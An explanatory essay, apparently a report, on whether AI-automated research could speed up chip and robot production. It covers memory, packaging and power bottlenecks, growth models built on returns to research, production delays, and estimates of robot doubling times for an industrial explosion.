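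Atomic Machines says its PrimeSwitch carries 150 amperes and opens in 50 microseconds, about 1,000 times as fast as a conventional relay for such currents (Popa, 2026, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*). Early customers are evaluating the switch, but The Vanguard USA found no independent test data.

AI's role in designing the relay is unclear. AI Central (2026), a newsletter, states that AI designed it. Holden claims more generally that the company's generative AI produces device designs and build instructions, but neither Holden's posts nor the company's page says that AI designed the relay. Atomic Machines' *The Matter Compiler* describes going straight from a written request to a finished product as a goal. AI Central adds that people still carry parts between the system's 13 machines. PrimeSwitch is therefore at most a partly closed loop, and a safer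 power supply adds computing power only indirectly.

### Memory, packaging, fabs and power

An AI accelerator needs a processor, memory, a package that joins them, and electricity. The scarcest of these limits how many accelerators a company can run. Suppose a company can obtain enough processors for 120,000 accelerators, packaging for 110,000, power for 100,000 and memory for 80,000 (all invented figures). It can run only 80,000. If AI then shrinks the processor by 10 per cent, the same wafers yield enough processors for about 133,000 accelerators, but memory still limits the company to 80,000.

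Memory may well be the tightest limit at present. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK hynix, a South Korean HBM maker, told investors in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary working memory (DRAM) were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). In its results, SK hynix (2026) forecasts that demand will exceed supply through 2030, because advanced processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build.

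SK hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so its forecast deserves some caution. But an operating margin of 80 per cent is hard to explain without a real shortage. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), customers want more than twice as much memory as SK hynix can supply, and some are saving memory by switching from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of eight. With 96 chips, a company can build 12 of the smaller stacks instead of eight of the larger ones, and so equip more accelerators. Each stack then holds a third less, although newer chips with more capacity make up for much of the difference.

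Memory can also limit the speed of a single accelerator. To produce each token for one user, a conventional language model reads essentially all its stored weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, this takes

100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 seconds

and faster multipliers do not change it. Serving many users at once makes better use of the multipliers, because the chip can apply the same weights to several requests.

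Packaging limits how much silicon and memory can work together. TSMC's CoWoS method places processors and memory stacks side by side on a base layer that connects them. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC makes packages with 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that over 98 per cent of them work. TSMC plans a version for 2028 with 14 times the exposure area and room for up to 20 memory stacks. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) adds that demand for CoWoS remains strong and that TSMC has promised to provide enough capacity.

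TSMC is also building fabs quickly. It is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张. The company expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, as 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports. To get more out of existing fabs, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to support 3-nanometre production.

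Electricity supply limits the whole data centre. SK hynix expects the power capacity that large cloud companies have secured to grow by over 100 per cent in 2027, and their investment by over 60 per cent. If so, memory could hold them back more than power, although companies may have contracts for electricity before they have a working connection. Where power is scarce, better cooling can help as much as a better chip. The cooling company Ferveret claims its system can get up to 35 per cent more computing from the same power supply, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *MIT researchers use cooling platform for AI nuclear work*. Researchers at MIT are now testing whether such gains are possible.

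### How fast a better chip raises total computing power

Imagine a group of data centres with a fixed power supply and chips that together provide 100 units of computing power. A new chip does 10 per cent more work per watt, and the owners replace a quarter of the original chips each year. After the first year, the total is

75 × 1.00 + 25 × 1.10 = 102.5

The total rises by another 2.5 units each year until all the old chips are gone. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, designers improve each year's chips by a further 10 per cent. In the other, the chips never improve, but the owners expand the fleet by 25 per cent a year.

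| End of year | One new chip, 10% better | Chips improve by 10% every year | Same chips, 25% more of them every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.5 | 102.5 | 125.0 |
| 2 | 105.0 | 107.8 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 107.5 | 116.0 | 195.3 |
| 4 | 110.0 | 127.6 | 244.1 |

A single 10 per cent improvement takes four years to reach the whole fleet. Installation begins 16 months after tape-out, so the full gain arrives more than five years after the design is finished. If chips improve by 10 per cent every year, the newest chips in year four are 46 per cent better than the originals, but the fleet as a whole is only 28 per cent better because three-quarters of its chips are older.

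Expansion has a far larger effect in this example, but it also needs 25 per cent more memory, packaging and electricity every year. The owners could replace half the fleet each year and get the full 10 per cent in two years, but they would need twice as many new chips. Faster replacement makes sense when electricity is the main limit, but when chips are scarcer than power, the owners gain more by keeping the old chips running and adding the new ones.

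## When better hardware speeds up its own improvement

A better chip takes years to raise the computing power of a whole fleet of chips. But if AI does the research behind new chips, the extra computing power also runs more AI researchers. They will find the next improvement sooner only if research speeds up by more than the next improvement gets harder.

### A model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of chips, measured as computing power per dollar, and let X be the total research done on them so far. Both start at 1. The model assumes that

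A = X^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is how many times chip efficiency (A) doubles each time accumulated research (X) doubles. If r is 2, doubling X makes chips four times as efficient. Doubling the number of researchers does not immediately double X, because X includes all past research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on chips bought with a fixed budget. Chips that are twice as efficient run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each year is proportional to A. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

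1. To double A, X has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The factor is 2 if r is 1, about 1.6 if r is 1.5, and about 2.7 if r is 0.7.
2. Each doubling of A therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. The chips are now twice as efficient, so research goes twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for this doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

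The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes two years.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times as long | Equally long | 0.79 times as long |
| First doubling | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Second | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Third | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| Fourth | 4.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 years |
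| Fifth | 6.6 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 107 years | 20 years | 8.7 years |

If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For r = 1.5, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 9.7 years. Solomonoff's calculation, in which every doubling took half as long as the last, is the extreme case of an unlimited r, where improvements never get harder to find.

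*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the growth of the world's population as an example of an r above 1. More people grew more food and also invented better ways of farming, so doubling the population more than doubled the number of people it could feed. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed, so even an acceleration that lasts two thousand years can end.

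In this model, progress can be fast without accelerating. If researchers were twice as productive from the start, every time in the table would halve, but the doublings for r = 0.7 would still get longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in a similar model, and concludes that a loop can begin to amplify itself before anyone can see an acceleration. It also finds that organisations that share their improvements can reach this state together even if none of them would alone. This matters for chips because improvements pass between the many companies that design chips, manufacture them and build the chipmaking machines.

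### What a delay changes

In the model, every small improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, chips with a new design first have to be manufactured and installed in a data centre, which takes 8 to 16 months with current methods. Suppose new chips arrive every two years, and all research in between runs on the old ones. The table compares this case with the one without a delay. Both have an r of 1.5 and start with the same amount of research per year.

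| Year | Chip efficiency if improvements help immediately | Chip efficiency if new chips arrive every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 18 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 187 | 14 |
| 10 | Infinite (from year 9.7) | 41 |
| 12 | Infinite | 154 |

With the delay, efficiency never becomes infinite, because only six new generations of chips can arrive in 12 years and each improves on the last by a finite factor. Progress still accelerates. The first new generation is 1.7 times as efficient as the one before it, and the sixth is 3.8 times as efficient as the fifth.

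Ord proves a general version of this. A quantity that grows in rounds can become infinite by a certain date only if it grows without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit in before that date. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shorten fast enough, because their total never exceeds two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. How much each round improves the chips doesn't affect this condition, as long as the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

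Ord doubts that the rounds can get arbitrarily short. Some loops in AI development, such as rewriting the program that surrounds a language model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He estimates that designing a successor to EUV, the lithography used for today's most advanced chips, would take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened each round, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

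Hardly anyone who uses such models expects infinite efficiency. The delay matters because it makes chips less efficient in the years before that point. In year eight, the chips in the table are 14 times as efficient instead of 187 times, even though r is the same.

### The returns to hardware research

The best-known evidence on r comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. 80,000 Hours summarises figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings, and a million-fold increase is about 19.9, so

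r ≈ 19.9 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8

80,000 Hours describes this as a fivefold increase in computing power for each doubling of investment, but the figures imply a 27-fold increase, or nearly five doublings. It also attributes some of the gains to economies of scale rather than research.

Even with an r of nearly 5, each doubling in chip efficiency takes more research than the last. This is consistent with Bloom's study, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites for the rising research effort behind semiconductors. If r is 5 and the amount of research done each year stays the same, each doubling takes 2^(1/5), or 1.15, times as long as the last. If the first took two years, the tenth would take about seven. The industry avoided this slowdown by spending more and more on research. If AI did the research and its capacity doubled with every doubling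 in chip efficiency, each doubling would instead take 1.15 ÷ 2, or 0.57, times as long as the last.

Davidson and his co-authors also start from an r of about 5, based on computing power per dollar, and then adjust it in several steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r after it |
|---|---|
| None: all research inputs grow together | About 5 |
| AI multiplies only the thinking, assumed to be 60% of the inputs | About 3 |
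| Better chips also allow the training of more capable AI | About 6 |
| Easy improvements run out | About 4 |
| Chips approach the limits of current technology | Lower, but still above 1 |

The reduction from 5 to 3 is necessary because the historical figure includes laboratories, test wafers and machines as well as engineers. AI can multiply the thinking without adding a single etching machine. If thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, a simple formula for the total amount of research is

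research = thinking^0.6 × equipment^0.4

Doubling only the thinking then multiplies research by 2^0.6, or 1.52. With an r of 5, chip efficiency rises by a factor of 1.52^5, or 8, which is three doublings. If the equipment doubled too, the factor would be 32.

The later steps are rougher. The estimate goes back up to 6 because a company with better chips can run more AI researchers and also train better ones. The reductions after that are guesses, and the whole piece is presented as a rough research note. But the exact value of r makes only a modest difference, since each doubling takes 0.56 times as long as the last if r is 6 and 0.63 times as long if it is 3. It matters more whether r is above 1. By the formula above, an r of 5 would fall below 1 only if thinking made up less than a fifth of the inputs.

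### How likely each loop is to accelerate

From such estimates, Davidson and colleagues judge how likely each loop is to accelerate once AI has fully automated it.

| Loop | Basis of the estimate | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | r of about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | About 50% |
| Chip technology alone | r of about 4, less an allowance for limits | About 65% |
| Chip production alone | Twice as many robots can build twice as many, and may also improve robot technology | About 80% |
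| Software and chip technology | Sum of the r values | About 75% |
| All three | Sum of the r values | About 90% |

The values of r add up because effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose that r is only 0.7 for software and 0.7 for chips, and that research in both fields grows at the same rate. Effective compute then grows as

X^0.7 × X^0.7 = X^1.4

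Neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would, and each doubling of effective compute would take 0.82 times as long as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, which is another reason software may need better hardware. In an extreme case, AI capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100 while algorithmic efficiency improves from 50 to 100, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000. If efficiency then improves to 200, capability stays at 10,000 until someone adds more chips.

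The percentages are judgements, not the results of a calculation. They also assume that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerates would be

1 − 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.825

or about 83 per cent, even before their r values are added together. Davidson and colleagues give only 75 per cent for the combination. They explain that some possible obstacles would weaken several loops at once. For example, extra intelligence might not help much with research, or extra computing power might not make AI much more intelligent.

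The percentages apply only after AI has taken over all the work in a loop, which it has not done for any of the three. They also leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation, cultural resistance and conflict. Davidson and colleagues say the overall likelihood of acceleration is therefore lower. Local opposition is already one such bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

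### How far progress could go

A loop that accelerates will eventually approach a physical limit. Forethought estimates how much each loop could increase effective compute before that happens.

| Loop | Room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 in the body of the essay, 10^13 in its summary |
| Chip technology | About 10^6 |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10^5 |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | A further 10^9 |

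Forethought translates these numbers into capabilities by assuming that every thousand-fold increase brings an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Chip technology would then allow two more such advances. The assumption extends a recent trend far beyond the observed range.

For chips, the estimate amounts to about as much progress as the industry made between 1971 and 2011, which was also a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. At the old pace of two years per doubling, it would take 40 years. The growth model allows a rough comparison. With an r of 3, a first doubling in two years and no delays, all 20 doublings would take 5.4 years. But if each doubling needed a new generation of chips, and no generation could take less than a year, they would take

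2 + 1.26 + 18 × 1 ≈ 21 years

The minimum time for a generation therefore has a much larger effect than whether r is 3 or 6. The result is close to the five to 20 years that 80,000 Hours gives for a gradual acceleration driven mainly by chips and robots. According to 80,000 Hours, people with a background in economics tend to expect this slower course, while those from mathematics, physics and computer science more often expect an explosion in software within 3 to 12 months.

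Fast software progress could also speed up hardware progress. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI software improves by a factor of a million or more within months. The resulting AI systems then shorten the delays in chip development and production, so the hardware loops are already fast when they start. This depends on how much of the delay better ideas can remove. Forethought thinks effective compute might at some point double in a day, but says it is hard to know how fast chip technology could improve.

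All these calculations keep r constant, but r will change. If r starts at 3 and falls by 0.2 with each doubling, it reaches 1 after ten doublings, when chips are about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last. Falling returns might therefore end the acceleration long before chips reach their physical limits, but still allow very large gains.

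Some limits are much closer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed can become only twice as fast. The calculation on Jalapeño that now reaches 89 per cent can become only 12 per cent faster. Early gains from AI may come largely from such improvements, because they are easy to find and check, so it would be a mistake to project their pace forward. The million-fold estimate for chips also depends on technologies beyond today's silicon, while the historical r comes from four decades of shrinking the same basic kind of transistor. Nobody knows whether research on a replacement would be as productive.

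### Tasks that AI cannot do

The most common objection to these models is that they treat research as a single activity that AI either does or doesn't do. Research consists of many tasks, and the ones AI can't do limit how fast the whole process can go. If people still do half of the work, research can never become more than twice as fast, so the r in the growth model hardly matters.

The usual reply is that the human share of the work will shrink as AI improves. The table shows how much difference this makes by comparing two cases. Humans do half the work at the start of both, but their share stays fixed in one and halves every time the AI's speed doubles in the other.

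| Speed of AI compared with the start | Speed of research if people's share stays at 50% | Speed of research if people's share keeps halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 10.9 |

In the right-hand column, research speeds up almost in proportion to AI after the first few doublings. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), using a much more general model in which research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Ord includes this work among the models that treat the loop as continuous,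 so his argument about delays applies to the six-year figure.

The reply is sound, but it makes the objection depend on the pace of automation, which the models cannot predict. For chips, AI has advanced quickly on circuit code but slowly on manufacturing processes. If the remaining tasks were no harder to automate than the earlier ones, the human share might keep halving. If they require physical experiments or a fab engineer's experience, it could stay at 20 or 30 per cent for many years.

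The chip itself can also contain a bottleneck. Suppose a chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory. If AI makes the arithmetic ten times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the chip is 1.8 times as fast. Another tenfold improvement in arithmetic would make it only 1.98 times as fast as the original. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same pattern in algorithms and call it a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls until AI can improve the rest.

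### Experiments need machines and money

Even a loop with no human tasks needs equipment, which for AI software means computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. Adding more researchers in parallel is of little use if they cannot run their experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new model, and find possible workarounds for both.

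For hardware, the equipment includes test wafers and fab machines. The adjustment of r from 5 to 3 already allows for this, but it may be too optimistic because it is based on a share of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, if companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much research would rise if they used 1 per cent more of it, but not if they used 1,000 times more. The table compares two possibilities that both fit today's 60 per cent share.

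| Amount of thinking, with the same equipment | Research if thinking can partly replace equipment | Research if every experiment needs a fixed amount of both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | No increase |
| 10 times | 4 times | No increase |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | No increase |

Chips probably fall somewhere in between. More thought can improve the choice of experiments and replace some of them with simulation, but someone eventually has to process a wafer. Even for software, where data are easier to obtain, researchers have not settled how well labour and experimental computing substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

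Another reply is that revenue from successful AI will pay for the equipment. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI companies' revenue grows four- to fivefold a year, faster than their computing power, which grows three- to fourfold. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker might earn $20 or more an hour. Companies could spend the profit on research equipment as well as chips, so the feedback loop would be driven by reinvested profit rather than by ideas.

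That loop has its own limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their spending largely with investors' money, which depends on expectations as well as revenue. Spending also can't outgrow the economy for long. If it started at 1 per cent of the world's output and tripled every year, it would reach 81 per cent after four years. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI made the economy grow very quickly, which would require far more than better chip designs.

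### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself without more people or chips. Their measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The calculation has three parts:

1. Returns to research. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1.
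2. Effect of efficiency on capability. Doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of its algorithms does the same.
3. Effect of capability on research. This is the part nobody has measured well, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

With an r of 1, each doubling in efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. To keep up, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double the research done each year, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

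The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measurable benefit for software engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent per point. Reaching 15 per cent would have required a gain of more than ninefold. In terms of the growth model, 4.5 points at 9 per cent each raise research by a factor of about 1.5 when it needs to double, so each doubling in efficiency would take about 1.36 times as long as the last. That is almost exactly the slowdown for an r of 0.7. AI progress is nevertheless fast, because companies keep adding people and chips.

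The 9 per cent figure is more likely too high than too low, because engineering is only part of research and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. But the figure is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself now, but that it is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

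Forecasts vary widely. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The study predates most of the recent gains in AI coding.

The calculation treats the supply of chips as fixed, so it does not test the hardware loops. Putting a hardware value of r into the same formula shows how different the threshold could be. With an r of 5, each doubling in chip efficiency needs only 1.15 times as much research as the last. If a doubling in efficiency also doubles the computing power for training and adds 4.5 points, AI would have to raise the total research done on chips by only

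1.15^(1/4.5) ≈ 1.03

or 3 per cent per point. This is a much lower threshold than 15 per cent, which is consistent with the higher chance that Davidson and colleagues give to the chip technology loop. But the total includes laboratories and machines, and AI has so far taken over much less of the work at chipmakers than at AI companies. No chipmaker has published an estimate of how much a more capable AI model adds to its research, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the extension of their model to hardware for future work.

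## How fast robots could build more robots

The chip production loop needs robots that build factories and more robots, so that production can grow without waiting for more workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call rapid, accelerating growth of this kind an "industrial explosion". They estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year, though they describe their analysis as a rough research note. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

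### Factories that together make all their own machines

Davidson and Hadshar picture robots replicating through a set of factories that together make every machine they use. They think an individual robot probably won't be able to build a copy of itself, though the phrase "self-replicating robot" suggests one that can.

A robot arm contains electric motors, which a factory makes with winding machines. A second factory uses lathes to build the winding machines, a third builds the lathes, and mines and smelters supply the metal. This whole set of machines and facilities can replicate once it can produce another of everything in it, including the lathes and smelters. If it can make everything except ball bearings, it has to buy those from outside and can grow only as fast as the supply of bearings allows.

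Many of the first robots may have a human shape, because engineers designed most existing equipment for people. Later robots can have other shapes. For example, a robot's drill can attach directly to its arm, with no handle or trigger.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start later than the software loop, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Even once a capable robot exists, making millions of copies would take years.

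### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones that let an AI system follow their work and advise them as they go. If a bricklayer walks to a distant pallet 40 times a day, the system might tell someone to move the pallet closer. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reasoning |
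|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | People whose office work AI has taken over move to manual jobs |
| All three | About 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

*The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this tenfold gain could arrive within a few years, which seems optimistic. Some top firms owe their lead to better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts part of the gain twice. Ten times the output also needs far more steel, electricity and machines, however well AI directs the workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller numbers in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He cites official statistics showing that a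 plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average plant, and assumes that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

In the second stage, robots gradually replace the workers. People keep the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage, until robots can do those too. The factories can then replicate without people.

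In the third stage, the machines become very small, because small things are faster to build. A cube with 1-centimetre sides has 6 square centimetres of surface per cubic centimetre of volume, and a cube with 1-millimetre sides has 60, so it can take in material ten times as fast for its size. Davidson and Hadshar imagine tiny machines that assemble a wide range of products, a technology that nobody has yet developed. They don't consider any stage inevitable, since people may choose to stop earlier.

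### Estimating the first doubling from factories

The speed of the second stage depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

The first compares the value of a factory's buildings and equipment with its value added, which is what its products are worth minus the materials it buys:

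doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year

If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year in the form of new equipment, it can equip a second factory like itself in one year. If it adds only half a billion, it needs two. For US manufacturing in 2022, the figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government's statistics office for the economy, give

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2.1 years

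Davidson and Hadshar's summary table has this fraction upside down, and their text gives both amounts in billions when they must be in trillions. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the bureau's data to put the value of all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing's share of that would be a fifth if it were $5.4 trillion, but only 0.02 per cent if it were $5.4 billion.

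The simple ratio also leaves out two things that partly offset each other. New machines start producing before the whole stock has doubled, which shortens the doubling time to about 1.4 years. But if 8 per cent of the machines and buildings wear out each year (an assumed figure), the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years.

Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would also cost money, but automated factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar judge that the longer hours would more than make up for the cost of labour. They then assume that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the estimate from 2.1 years to between six months and a year. Most of the reduction from two years to one therefore comes from the assumption about better management, for which the evidence is weak.

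### Estimating it from what a robot earns

The second method asks how soon a robot could pay for another robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it works three times as many hours and twice as productively as the average person. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

$100,000 ÷ ($40,000 × 6) ≈ 0.42 years

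or five months. Their table inverts this fraction as well.

Five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the factory that makes it. Suppose a factory's owner spreads its cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double every year, the number of factories has to double too, so each year's robots must pay for a whole new factory instead of a tenth of one. If F is the part of the $100,000 that pays for factories, and T is the doubling time in years, then

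$240,000 × T = ($100,000 − F) + F × 10 ÷ T

The left side is what a robot earns in one doubling time, and the right side is what another robot then costs. Davidson and Hadshar don't give a value for F, but the table shows how much it matters.

| Part of the price that pays for factories | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years |

This matches their estimate of one to two years. Building a factory usually takes that long, and a five-month doubling would require finishing one in weeks, at a much higher cost. But they suggest AI could halve the cost of a robot by replacing the human thinking that goes into making it, which brings the estimate back to a year or less. They trust this method less than the first.

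Other estimates of the payback time differ mainly because they assume different prices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates six months for a $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as a person. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. All of these estimates value the robot's work at today's wages. If millions of robots compete for the same jobs, the price of that work will fall. If it fell by half, a $100,000 robot would take ten months to pay for itself instead of five.

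The payback time does not strictly limit growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that outside investors would fund such profitable machines, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings allow, limited instead by factory capacity.

Davidson and Hadshar summarise both methods as giving a doubling time of about one year, but elsewhere in the note they write of a few years rather than months or decades. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, so a doubling time of two years has precedents. One year would be unusually fast for something as complex as a robot.

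### How experience could shorten each doubling

An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls as its makers gain practice, dropping by the same fraction each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots and the factories that make them cost half as much, the same effort produces twice as many, so their number grows twice as fast.

There are no reliable data for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar use other industries as a guide.

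| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

ARK Invest does not publish the data behind its figure. The figures for chips and the whole economy count doublings of research spending, not doublings of production, and the 0.2 for chips is equivalent to returns to research of about 5. Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an exception and expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

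If the first doubling takes 12 months and it takes k doublings to halve the cost, the time for the next doubling after n doublings is

12 × 2^(−n/k) months

| Doubling | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6.0 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Third | 3.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Sixth | 0.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
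| Total for ten doublings | 2.0 years | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by about 1,000. They would take ten years without learning, so learning from experience shortens the time by four to eight years.

### How fast the doublings could become

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast the number of robots could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours but are too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains and grow from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, their numbers can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think that the robot population might eventually double in days or weeks.

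They also check whether the Earth would run out of room for robots first. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. If robots used 5 per cent of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there would be enough for

10^16 ÷ 100 = 10^14 robots

This is a billion times as many as the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots built by 2025, so there is room for 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, the experience curves imply that the last would take about six days for k = 5 and nine hours for k = 3. For k = 1, it would take 0.03 seconds, which is absurd and shows that an experience curve can't be extrapolated this far.

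The comparison with animals is also weak because a fly larva eats sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot factory needs refined metal, chips and electricity. To double, the factory would also have to double the mines and power stations that supply it.

Delays are an even larger obstacle. Binder's series gives a formula for an economy in which new capital starts producing only after a delay of L years:

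g = a × e^(−gL)

Here g is the growth rate, and a is the value of new capital that each dollar of existing capital produces per year. If a is 0.8 and the delay is six months, g is about 0.59, and the economy doubles in 14 months, compared with ten months with no delay. If capital becomes five times as productive, growth becomes only 2.9 times as fast, because the delay takes up a larger share of each doubling time. To double every week with a six-month delay, each machine would have to produce over two billion times its own value in a year. Weekly doubling therefore requires machines to start working within days or weeks of the decision to build them.

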